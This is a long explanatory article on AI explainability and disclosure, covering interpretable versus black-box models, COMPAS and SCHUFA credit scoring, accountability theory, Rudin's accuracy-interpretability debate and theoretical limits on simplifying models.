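# AI capability and explainability: whether they conflict, and how much disclosure is enough

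## What is the difference between explaining an AI system and disclosing facts about it?

AI systems help banks decide whom to lend to and courts decide whom to release before trial. General-purpose language models write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks for users. When one of these systems makes a mistake or causes harm, someone has to be able to find out what happened and who is responsible.

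Explaining an AI system means giving reasons for what it produced, in a form that other people can use. Disclosing facts about it means passing information about the system, its developer or one of its decisions to someone outside the organisation that holds that information. Either can happen without the other. A company can publish every number inside a model that no one can explain, and a bank can give a refused applicant a good reason while keeping its scoring formula to itself.

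### What a model is, and why it can be opaque

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. For a credit model, the input might be a list of facts about a borrower, such as the number of late payments and the age of the oldest account, and the output a number that reflects the chance of default. The simplest version multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results:

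score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the facts about one borrower. The w's and b are the parameters, which are the same for every borrower, and training is the search for good values for them. Typically, a computer runs the function on past cases with known outcomes, measures how far the outputs are from those outcomes, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developer then applies the trained function to new cases.

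A language model works on the same principle. It takes in text in the form of numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, each feeding the next, and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Engineers choose the overall design and the training text, but nobody chooses the individual parameters, and a single parameter seldom has a meaning that a person could name.

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, this may be because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret.

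Meta released the language model Llama 3.1 for download in 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run it and look up every one of them. Disclosing these parameters does not explain why the model gave a particular answer, because each answer depends on billions of multiplications and additions at once.

COMPAS is close to the reverse case. Courts in the United States use this commercial tool in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. Experts designed its survey, and the developer used statistical models to choose and weight the characteristics that predict new offences. The developer describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five items: current age, age at first arrest, and three sub-scores for past violence, past non-compliance and problems with education or work. Anyone who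 had the weights could calculate this sum by hand, but they are a trade secret. Rudin concludes from the documentation that COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it, though she also notes that the real scores do not seem to follow a linear formula. Outsiders cannot confirm whether they do while the formula is secret.

### Interpretability, explainability and faithfulness

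Here, interpretability means how well people can understand the way a model turns inputs into outputs. Explainability means how well someone can give reasons for a model's outputs in a form people can use, whether or not anyone understands how the model works.

The literature does not use "explainability" and "interpretability" consistently. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) note that some researchers treat the two words as synonyms. They themselves use "explainable" for AI that shows people why a system made a choice but not how it got there, and "interpretable" for AI that shows them how. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) almost exactly reverses these meanings in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), where explainability answers "how" and interpretability answers "why".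 Anyone who finds either word in a law or a company policy therefore has to check what its author meant.

An inherently interpretable model has a structure that can itself serve as the explanation of its outputs. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data from Florida, but people can read them without it, and a defendant could check the prediction in a few seconds.

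To explain a black box, people have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output produced by a separate method after training. One well-known method, LIME, takes a single case, runs the black box on many slightly altered copies of it, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate which facts mattered most for that case and similar ones. Garouani and colleagues call this a local explanation, as opposed to a global one, which describes the whole model. They also report the complaint that LIME and similar methods only approximate the black box and so miss part of what it does.

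That complaint concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. An explanation can predict a model's outputs very well and still be unfaithful. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both correlate with race in her data, so a second model that used race could reproduce many of the predictions and yield the explanation that a person "is predicted to be arrested because they are black". A judge who read that would misunderstand how the first model made its prediction. Rudin would rather call such accounts summaries of predictions than explanations. A language model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, may also be unfaithful, since plausible text need not match the computation behind the answer.

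### What an organisation can disclose

Disclosure may cover a single decision, a model, or the developer's conduct. For a decision, the relevant facts are which data about a person went into it and what difference they made. For a model, they include its inputs, parameters and error rates. Conduct covers what the developer did and knew: which training data it chose, which tests it ran, what those tests showed and who approved the release. NIST treats all of this as part of transparency, including who made the deployment decisions, when and how.

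The German credit agency SCHUFA's scores show how the three differ. In the dispute behind *Case C‑634/21*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2023, a rejected loan applicant had asked how SCHUFA arrived at its rating. The agency cited trade secrecy and withheld the elements of the calculation and their weights. SCHUFA has since introduced what it calls the world's first completely transparent credit score. It uses twelve criteria, where the old score used about a hundred. Each criterion carries points, which people can add up themselves to get a total between 100 and 999.

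People still complained. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected accounts from people whose rating had dropped, in some cases from excellent to "good" or "sufficient", although their finances had not changed. One described the drop as neither transparent nor justified. A table of points shows how the points add up to a total. If the totals fell because SCHUFA had changed the formula, which seems likely for at least some of these people, they lacked an explanation of SCHUFA's own conduct, namely why it chose these criteria and weights.

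Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, reports that the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA still uses other models alongside the new score, including some more complex ones and a separate score for mortgages. An organisation can therefore disclose one model in full without giving people a complete picture of how it rates them.

Disclosing a formula does not always explain a decision, either. In a February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring business, the CJEU held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing a complex mathematical formula does not meet that duty.

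### Who needs the information, and for what

The person affected by a decision usually wants to correct it, contest it or do better next time. Chen (2024), in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, a record of a meeting of officials, companies and academics in Singapore, describes a loan applicant whom a bank's AI system turns down without a reason. If the bank told her which factors counted most, she could improve her next application or ask for a human to review this one. She could also catch plain mistakes, which may be more common than people assume. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if the people entering them get 1% wrong, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one error. (With 130 inputs and independent mistakes, the figure is about 73%.)

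A professional who uses a system has to combine its output with everything else they know. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A judge who doesn't know may assume that the score already covers the charge. One sentence about the model's inputs would be enough to let judges weigh the charge separately, with no explanation of any individual score.

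Auditors and regulators ask whether a system is right often enough, and for which groups of people. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2021) compared COMPAS results in Broward County, Florida, with later arrests, and broke the comparison down by sex, age, race and type of offence. This kind of work requires a large file of past scores and outcomes, but not the formula used to calculate the scores.

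The public relies mostly on journalists and researchers to judge whether anyone should use the system at all. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters found that black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be misclassified as being at higher risk of violent reoffending. They also fitted a statistical model to the scores and reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, even after controlling for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. Rudin objects that the fitted model does not explain COMPAS, which may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. This is a fair objection to treating the 45% figure as evidence of how COMPAS works, but it does not apply to the difference in error rates, which anyone can calculate by comparing scores with outcomes.

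### Accountability as a relation

All four audiences may want information for its own sake, but the usual argument for giving it to them is accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the standard scholarly definition, which treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as fines, penal sanctions or bad publicity. The forum need not impose these consequences itself. An ombudsman who can only publish findings may still get results because a parliament acts on them.

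Bovens holds that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is merely providing information. For the same reason, he denies that transparency amounts to accountability. Publicly available information may never come before a body with the power to ask follow-up questions. NIST's statement that "accountability presupposes transparency" is compatible with this view, since a body needs information to judge an actor. But a developer that publishes a long document of its own choosing and answers no questions about it has disclosed a good deal without being accountable to anyone.

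In an AI case, the actor is the company or public body that built or used the system, since a model cannot be accountable to anyone. The actor can be hard to identify. For example, Rudin points out that a prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in a risk score, while the company that sold the complicated scoring tool is unaffected.

Bovens's definition also uses "explain" in a second sense, in which an actor explains its own conduct, and this is easy to confuse with the technical sense. A developer that has no idea why its model produced a dangerous answer can still tell a regulator which tests it ran before release, what they found and why it went ahead, and the regulator can judge whether that was reasonable. Conversely, a complete explanation of a risk formula does not by itself justify a court's decision to jail people based on it.

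### Two separate questions

Debates about "AI transparency" tend to treat two questions as one. One is whether greater capability, meaning better performance at tasks, makes AI systems harder to understand. Rudin describes a widespread belief that more accurate models must be more complex and therefore harder to interpret, which she rejects for many kinds of data. This question is about technology, and experiments and proofs can help answer it.

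The other question is how much developers and users of AI should reveal of what they know, and to whom. This question would arise even if every model were simple, as COMPAS shows. The answer depends on what each audience would do with the information and on the drawbacks of revealing it. Legislators have begun to answer it in laws on what the developers of the most capable models must publish.

Explaining an AI system and disclosing facts about it are separate tasks, and doing one does not accomplish the other. A law that made the owner of COMPAS publish its formula would let a defendant recompute a risk score within hours. The same law applied to a large language model would give the defendant several hundred billion numbers, which would not by themselves explain the model's output.

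## Do more accurate prediction models have to be harder to understand?

When a prediction model's inputs are a table, such as one with a row for each borrower and a column for each fact about them, the most accurate model is often only slightly more accurate than one people can understand. Understandable models do far worse when the input is a photograph or a page of text. Much of the dispute over whether more accurate models must be harder to understand comes from people generalising from one of these situations to the other.

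### Where the belief came from

In a 2001 essay on the "two cultures" of statistics, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. Breiman had helped to develop decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions that end in a prediction. He had also invented the random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. A forest usually predicts better than a single tree, but nobody can follow hundreds of flow charts at once. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes the grades Breiman gave to trees, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He also reported that doctors would choose an interpretable model over a more accurate one.

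In August 2016, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) published a call for research on explainable AI with a chart showing accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rose from one type of model to the next. Rudin objects that DARPA drew the chart without data and put no units on its axes. She also doubts that anyone could make such a chart fairly, since it might mean comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

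The belief also shaped how people set up research. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. According to Rudin, the interpretable models and the explained black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data.

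### Rudin's objection

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but her claim mainly covers data whose columns already mean something to people, such as age or the number of late payments. She argues that once an analyst has prepared such data well, neural networks and random forests often do no better than much simpler models.

Her own experience comes from a project to predict which manholes in New York City's power grid would catch fire or explode. The data included notes typed by dispatchers and cable records from the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Her team improved the predictions much more by showing simple, interpretable models to the power engineers, whose comments helped it find errors in the data and refine the problem. Most published comparisons of models would miss such a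 gain because they run every algorithm on the same fixed dataset.

Rudin also thinks that Breiman compared complex models with the wrong simple ones. He mostly had in mind linear models, the weighted sums in which each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. For reoffending this is a poor fit, since the risk falls with age and then levels off. A generalised additive model, or additive model for short, replaces each weight with a curve:

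score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each curve depends on only one fact, so a person can plot it and read off how much that fact adds to the score at any value. The curves can represent much more complicated relationships than a linear model can, and the whole model may still fit on a sheet of paper.

Decision trees have also improved. Breiman's algorithm picked one question at a time and could easily miss a better tree of the same size. Newer algorithms search for the best model overall. The one that produced the three-rule model of rearrest described earlier, called CORELS, looks for the list of rules that minimises

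(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

Here λ is the penalty for each added rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On the Florida data, CORELS found the best possible list in under a minute, and its three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which has 130-odd inputs. This result is weak evidence about black boxes trained by a computer, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. But Rudin cites other studies of reoffending in which standard machine learning and interpretable models were about equally accurate.

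### Why noisy data leave room for simple models

To explain why simple models so often keep up, Rudin uses an observation from Breiman's own essay. He noticed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set is the collection of all these good models:

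R(e) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + e}

F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of a model f, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and e is the extra error tolerated. If f* is wrong 30% of the time and e is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong at most 31% of the time.

Noise makes this set large. Data are noisy when people with identical records can have different outcomes. Two borrowers may have the same income, debts and payment history, but one loses her job and defaults. No model can predict both outcomes correctly from the records alone. Noise also makes good models hard to tell apart. If a model is right on 70% of 1,000 test cases, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point lead over another model may be luck.

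Rudin and her colleagues add that when data are noisy, a complicated model tends to fit chance patterns in the training cases and so does worse on new ones. The analyst therefore restricts F to simpler models, and a larger share of the remaining models are then about equally good.

A large Rashomon set is also more likely to contain a simple model. Models can be pictured as points in space, with those that make similar predictions close together. If the set is big enough to contain a ball of models around a wiggly curve, the ball probably also includes a smoother curve. The smoother curve is simpler, and its error is within the margin because it lies inside the set.

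Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), described this pattern in a published comment on Breiman's essay. Rudin's 2025 paper recounts his evidence. Hoadley found that his models with 27 to 36 borrower characteristics all performed equally well on test data. He then tried adding adjustments for combinations of characteristics to his scorecard, an additive model, but none improved it. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had earlier trained on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. Later results on FICO data agree with Hoadley's, though his account covers only one company's data.

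The main published reply to Rudin is *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023). They point out that her argument assumes that Rashomon sets are usually large and that large ones contain simple models, and say that she doesn't rigorously justify either assumption. They add that a decision tree becomes unreadable if it grows large enough, and that even if a good simple model exists, finding it may take too long.

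The work on noise partly answers this, because it gives a reason to expect large sets for some problems. It also narrows the claim. Rudin now says that the argument holds where there is enough noise and where simple models can approximate complex ones well, which leaves out many important problems. (There are also formal results on how far anyone can simplify a model, which the next section covers.)

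### What researchers found when they compared models

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts an early survey of the evidence in which David Hand showed that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. The remaining gap of up to a tenth may or may not matter. In a later test on nearly 100 datasets, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a simple model was as accurate as a black box on almost 70% of them and less accurate on the rest.

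*It's Just Not That Simple*, a 2022 paper by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, tested both accuracy and human understanding on two public-policy problems. One was to predict which of about 1,000 Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. The black-box models were forests and boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier trees. The interpretable models were single decision trees and several kinds of linear model.

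The best black box and the best interpretable model were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy on both problems. But the assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they cared about how many of the top-scoring quarter really were expensive. On this measure, the best black box scored 85% and the best interpretable model 78%. For the students, both scored 77%. Models with similar overall accuracy can therefore differ in the part of the ranking that people act on.

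Bell and colleagues then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person used one black box and one interpretable model. They had to predict each model's output for a given student or house and name the input that mattered most. On average, people did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing.

This result challenges the assumption that a readable model is automatically easier to use, but it is weaker evidence about interpretability itself. All participants, including those who used a black box, saw a ranking of the model's most important inputs. Anticipating an output is also a different task from checking how the model reached it, which a defendant or an auditor may need to do. The participants spent about ten minutes on the survey and had nothing at stake. The study included no additive models or neural networks, so it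 did not test the kind of simple model that Rudin recommends most strongly for tabular data.

Kruschel and colleagues filled part of this gap in 2025 with a comparison focused on additive models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025), which Kruschel co-wrote, cites the comparison as evidence that additive models predict about as well as black boxes on tabular data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) calls it strong evidence against the trade-off, but notes that it used a narrow set of datasets and left out other interpretable methods.

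Billa and colleagues ran a much broader test of interpretable models. They count sixteen methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for predicting categories, although four appear in both groups. They trained these on 216 real datasets. The methods for predicting numbers ranked in a clear order. The explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, came first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear models were near the bottom. For predicting categories, the explainable boosting machine had a slight lead, and most of the other methods were hard to rank.

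The study included no black-box models, so it cannot show how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing an interpretable model. It does show how much accuracy varies among interpretable models. A researcher who compares a neural network only with linear regression will tend to find a larger trade-off than one who also tries an additive model.

In the same study, the more flexible interpretable models took between ten and a hundred times as much computation to train as the basic ones. The researchers call this extra computation an "interpretability tax". An algorithm that searches for the smallest accurate decision tree took about a hundred times as long as the ordinary method, and produced much smaller trees with very slightly worse predictions. The extra computation was small in absolute terms, since the researchers limited final training to 300 seconds on one processor core. For a bank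 or a court system, an analyst's time would be a much larger expense.

### An example: college admissions in Denmark

In Denmark, 25% to 30% of students in higher education drop out. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could predict before admission which students would finish. Danish institutions rank most applicants by their average school grade. Applicants can also ask for a second ranking, in which people assess them individually.

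The researchers used national records and measured each ranking by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the ranking gives a higher place to a randomly chosen student who finished than to a randomly chosen student who did not. A coin toss would score 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

| Method | AUC | Gain over grade average |
|---|---|---|
| Grade average and study programme | 64.6% | – |
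| LSTM (an older neural network for sequences) | 67.4% | 2.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 68.5% | 3.9 points |
| Boosted trees | 68.5% | 3.9 points |
| Transformer | 69.6% | 5.0 points |

Logistic regression is a weighted sum that the model converts into a probability. The transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and here it processed each student's grades as a sequence. Out of 1,000 random pairs of students, the grade average puts 646 in the right order, logistic regression 685 and the transformer 696. Logistic regression therefore provides 39 of the 50 extra correct pairs, or 78% of the total gain. (The paper's text gives its gain as 4.1 points, but the AUC scores imply 3.9.)

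More complex models were not reliably more accurate. The LSTM is far harder to understand than logistic regression and had a lower AUC. Adding information improved accuracy about as much as using a better model did. When the researchers gave the simpler models all the information they had, including family background and application details, the AUC rose by up to 1.2 points. Some of that information would be unlawful or unfair to use in admissions, so adding it is not always an option.

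The results fit the argument about noise. Whether a student finishes a degree depends on health, money, friendships and many other things that school grades do not measure. With all the available data, the best model in the study reached an AUC of only 70.5%. This means that when it compared a student who finished with one who didn't, it ranked them in the wrong order about three times in ten.

The results from Nielsen and colleagues also count against the strongest form of Rudin's view. She writes that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on noisy problems because they can't. The transformer's lead of 1.1 points is small, but with standard errors of around 0.3 points it is probably real. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between complexity and performance.

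They then simulated a recent 10% cut in university places by rejecting the lowest-ranked tenth of students in each programme. A good ranking rejects few students who would have graduated. Among students admitted on grades, the completion rate of the rejected group was at least 9.8 percentage points lower with any of the models than with the grade average. Among those whom people had assessed individually, it was at least 6.5 points lower. Officials could get most of this benefit from logistic regression.

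However, even logistic regression makes admissions less transparent than they are now. Applicants can calculate their grade average and know roughly where they stand before they apply. The result of a formula that weights some grades more than others is harder to predict and to dispute, even if the authorities publish the formula. Applicants may lose the most transparency when any model replaces the average, while the step from logistic regression to a transformer matters more to the people who have to check the system.

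### Where simple models fall behind

Rudin herself distinguishes noisy problems from non-noisy ones. Recognizing a chair in a photograph is non-noisy, because two identical photographs cannot have different correct answers. Such problems have much less of the noise that creates a large Rashomon set, meaning many different models with nearly equal accuracy, and a model keeps improving as it picks up finer detail. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both computer vision and language.

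Crook and colleagues explain why simple models struggle with images and text, where the inputs are pixels or fragments of words. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so someone must first turn the pixels into meaningful features, such as "has four legs" or "has a flat seat". Researchers tried for decades to write such features by hand, but the results weren't good enough. People recognise chairs easily but can't state the rule in terms of pixels, and there may be too many relevant features for anyone to write down. Neural networks learn their own features, which are accurate but spread over many parameters.

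Rudin's counterexample is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat look like those of known clay-coloured sparrows. The comparison is part of the model's actual calculation, and the network was about as accurate as the black box it came from. But a person can read only the last step. A deep network still decides what counts as similar, and its workings are as hard to follow as before. (Researchers have also tried to build interpretable language models, which a later section discusses.)

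Tables can defeat simple models too. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models stay competitive on tables, especially small ones, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many facts. An interaction means that the effect of one fact depends on another. Imagine two drugs that each cure a disease, but cancel each other out if a patient takes both. An additive model would need

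- a low score for neither drug, f₁(0) + f₂(0), and for both, f₁(1) + f₂(1)
- a high score for the first drug alone, f₁(1) + f₂(0), and for the second alone, f₁(0) + f₂(1)

The two low scores add up to f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1), and so do the two high scores. Two low numbers cannot have the same total as two high ones, so no choice of curves can produce these scores.

The remedy is to add a term for the pair, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a person can still read as a coloured grid. This works if only a few pairs matter. With 30 facts there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, and a model that needs thousands of such terms is technically additive but too large for a person to understand. Boosted trees handle these combinations automatically. They also generally outperform deep neural networks on tabular data, so the most accurate black box there has often been a large collection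 of trees.

Tabular foundation models may be changing this. These are large neural networks trained on many tables, which can then make predictions for a new table from examples. Neither Bell and colleagues nor Nielsen and colleagues tested one, so their results do not show how far a readable model would fall behind it. But foundation models could also help build readable ones. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using them to choose which interactions an additive model should include. The foundation model would then be used during development, while the model that makes the decisions would remain additive.

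Medicine is a mixed case because it uses both tabular data and images. The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that interpretable models will sometimes be less accurate in this field. They share Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold", but they would rather admit the trade-off and decide each case openly.

### Readable models can still mislead

People can draw the wrong conclusions even from a model whose structure they can read. In the study by Bell and colleagues, many participants who saw a decision tree assumed that the top question was the most important, despite instructions to the contrary.

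Additive models have a subtler problem, which is that their plots can show a fact driving the outcome when it has no direct effect. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) demonstrates this with artificial data, where the direct effects were known because the researchers wrote the formula for the outcome. One fact with a direct effect, X₅, was almost entirely determined by another, X₃, which had none. An additive model trained with X₅ had a prediction error of 0.528, and one trained with X₃ in its place had an error of 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The second model's plots still showed X₃ driving the outcome.

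Facts in real data are often correlated, such as age and length of credit history in a lender's records. Two equally accurate additive models could therefore attribute the same refusal to different facts. Each explanation would correctly describe how that model scored the applicant, but either could mislead her about what makes people like her default.

Rosenberger and colleagues illustrated how many alternatives there can be by training 92 additive models to predict demand for rental bikes from at most five facts. The models all had comparable accuracy but differed in which facts they used, how detailed their curves were and how many interactions they included.

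A large Rashomon set makes it likely that an accurate and readable model exists, but it also means that the data do not identify one model as the true account. Breiman made this second point against statisticians who fitted a simple model and announced that they had found how nature works. An organisation that chooses an interpretable model should therefore be ready to explain why it chose that one over equally accurate alternatives.

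### When the trade-off is real

Prediction models face a real trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding when the correct answer follows almost entirely from the input, but only through combinations of many details that nobody can name. This is true of most work with images, sound and language, and of some tabular data. The trade-off is usually small when outcomes are noisy and the columns in the data already mean something to people, as in much of credit scoring, criminal justice and education.

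Even a small loss of accuracy can matter, so the choice of the margin e in the definition of the Rashomon set is partly a value judgement. A loss of one percentage point may be acceptable in exchange for a model that judges and defendants can check, but in a screening test for a deadly disease the same loss could lead to deaths. The margin should also apply to the decision at hand, because in the King County figures a gap of one point in overall accuracy became seven points among the houses that assessors would visit.

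Crook and colleagues suggest treating development time as a third quantity alongside performance and explainability. A skilled team with a month may find a readable model that matches the black box, but with only two days it may have to choose between performance and explainability. They add that a fair comparison would give the same month to people trying to explain the black box, a comparison Rudin does not consider. Rudin replies in effect that the harm a flawed model can do in a high-stakes decision outweighs the time analysts spend.

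An organisation can measure the trade-off in any particular case. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. If a company claimed to need the black box, outsiders could then see how many percentage points of accuracy it added.

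## Is there a mathematical limit to explaining a complex model?

An explanation that is simpler than the model it explains must be wrong about at least one input. The proof is short and holds for every model. It is much harder to establish how often such an explanation is wrong and whether the mistakes matter, and the published theorems settle less of this than their papers' titles suggest.

### Explanations as short programs

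In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats a model as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. For example, g could be a small decision tree fitted to the outputs of a neural network.

Rao measures simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a function g. A function that answers "yes" to everything has a very small K. If a function's answers follow no pattern, its K is about as large as the full table of answers, because a program can do little better than store the table. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. No general method can compute K, so for a real model people can usually find only upper limits, such as the size of the file that holds its parameters.

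Rao then defines an error function and a length function for each model f:

ε(k) = the smallest error of any g with K(g) ≤ k

κ(d) = the smallest k for which some g with K(g) ≤ k has an error of at most d

The error can be either the average over inputs that occur in practice or the largest error on any single input. The functions ε and κ describe the same trade-off. If ε(100) is 0.05, then 100 bits are enough to reduce the error to 5%, so κ(0.05) is at most 100.

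### The complexity gap theorem

Rao's complexity gap theorem holds that if an explanation g is simpler than the model f it explains, the two must differ on at least one input. Simpler means that K(g) is smaller than K(f), where K is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. But that program would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is a contradiction.

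The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of K, and it guarantees only one disagreement. Counting gives a better idea of how rare exact short explanations are. If a model gives a yes-or-no answer based on ten yes-or-no facts, the facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A model can answer each combination in two ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰ programs of at most 100 bits, which is just under 2¹⁰¹. Each program computes at most one of the models, so fewer than one model in 2⁹²³ has an exact explanation of 100 bits or less.

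Rough explanations of that length are almost as rare. Any given program agrees with a randomly chosen model on about half the inputs, and the chance that it agrees on at least three quarters is below 2⁻¹⁸⁴. Even with 2¹⁰¹ programs to choose from, fewer than one model in 2⁸³ has a 100-bit explanation that is right on at least three quarters of inputs.

Rao extends this result too far, to programs almost as long as the full table. A program could store 600 of the 1,024 answers and, for the other 424, always give whichever answer is more common among them. It would be right on at least 812 inputs, or 79%, for any model. Rao's proof holds only for programs up to about 18% of the table's length.

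Trained models are also far from random. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes a test on neural networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. The researchers set the parameters at random, and the functions that came up often were all simple. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews more evidence of this bias but also reports some settings, unusual in practice, where it breaks down. The counting argument therefore applies to nearly all possible models but perhaps to few of those that developers produce.

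A model can be far from random and still be much too long to read. Suzuki and Wang estimate in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) that a person reading English day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 16 bits per parameter, would take about 1,600 years to read. A shorter program might compute the same function, but nobody knows how much shorter.

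### How length grows with the number of inputs

Rao also considers smooth models, whose output cannot change abruptly. Between any two inputs, the output changes by at most L times the distance between them. One way to explain such a model is to cut the space of inputs into small cubes and list the output at the centre of each. If every variable lies between 0 and 1, L is 1 and the tolerated error is 0.1, this takes 5 entries for one variable, 64 for two, about 249,000 for five and 1.1 trillion for ten.

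These figures are upper limits, so a list of this length is always enough, but not every model needs one. For example, the average of ten inputs is a smooth function, and one line of code computes it exactly. Rao argues that exponential growth is unavoidable, but supports this with a lower limit that grows only roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. A counting argument like the one above shows that some smooth functions do need exponentially long explanations, but a particular model may not be one of them.

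Real data can also be simpler than the number of inputs suggests. Rao's example is data with 1,000 measurements that vary in only about ten independent ways, so the length of the list grows as it would with ten inputs.

Greater accuracy does not always require a longer explanation. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) examines how well decision trees built from simple questions can imitate a given classifier. Suppose the classifier answers "yes" for points inside a circle, and the tree can ask which side of a straight line a point is on. The tree can approximate the circle to any accuracy, but it may need more and more questions if many data points lie close to the edge. If no data fall in a thin ring around the circle, a polygon with a fixed number of sides separates the points perfectly, so a tree of fixed size is enough for any level of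 accuracy.

### Explaining one region of a model

A local explanation only has to hold for inputs close to one case. Any global explanation also holds for those inputs, so the shortest local explanation is never longer than the shortest global one.

A local explanation can be much shorter. In the smooth model with L equal to 1, suppose one applicant scores 0.62. Every applicant within a distance of 0.1 must score between 0.52 and 0.72, so "about 0.62" is a good enough explanation for that region. With ten inputs, this one number replaces a list of 1.1 trillion. Rao claims that local explanations stay nearly this short for larger regions too, but the proof assumes that a program can return the right value for each part of the region without storing those values, which is possible only if the values follow a pattern.

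However, "about 0.62" only repeats the prediction. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, count an explanation as informative only if it narrows down the model's behaviour on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that several popular methods fail this test when the model may be arbitrarily complex. One of them reports the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input feature changes. If the output can change arbitrarily sharply, the gradient for one applicant is compatible with any outcome for another, however similar the two are.

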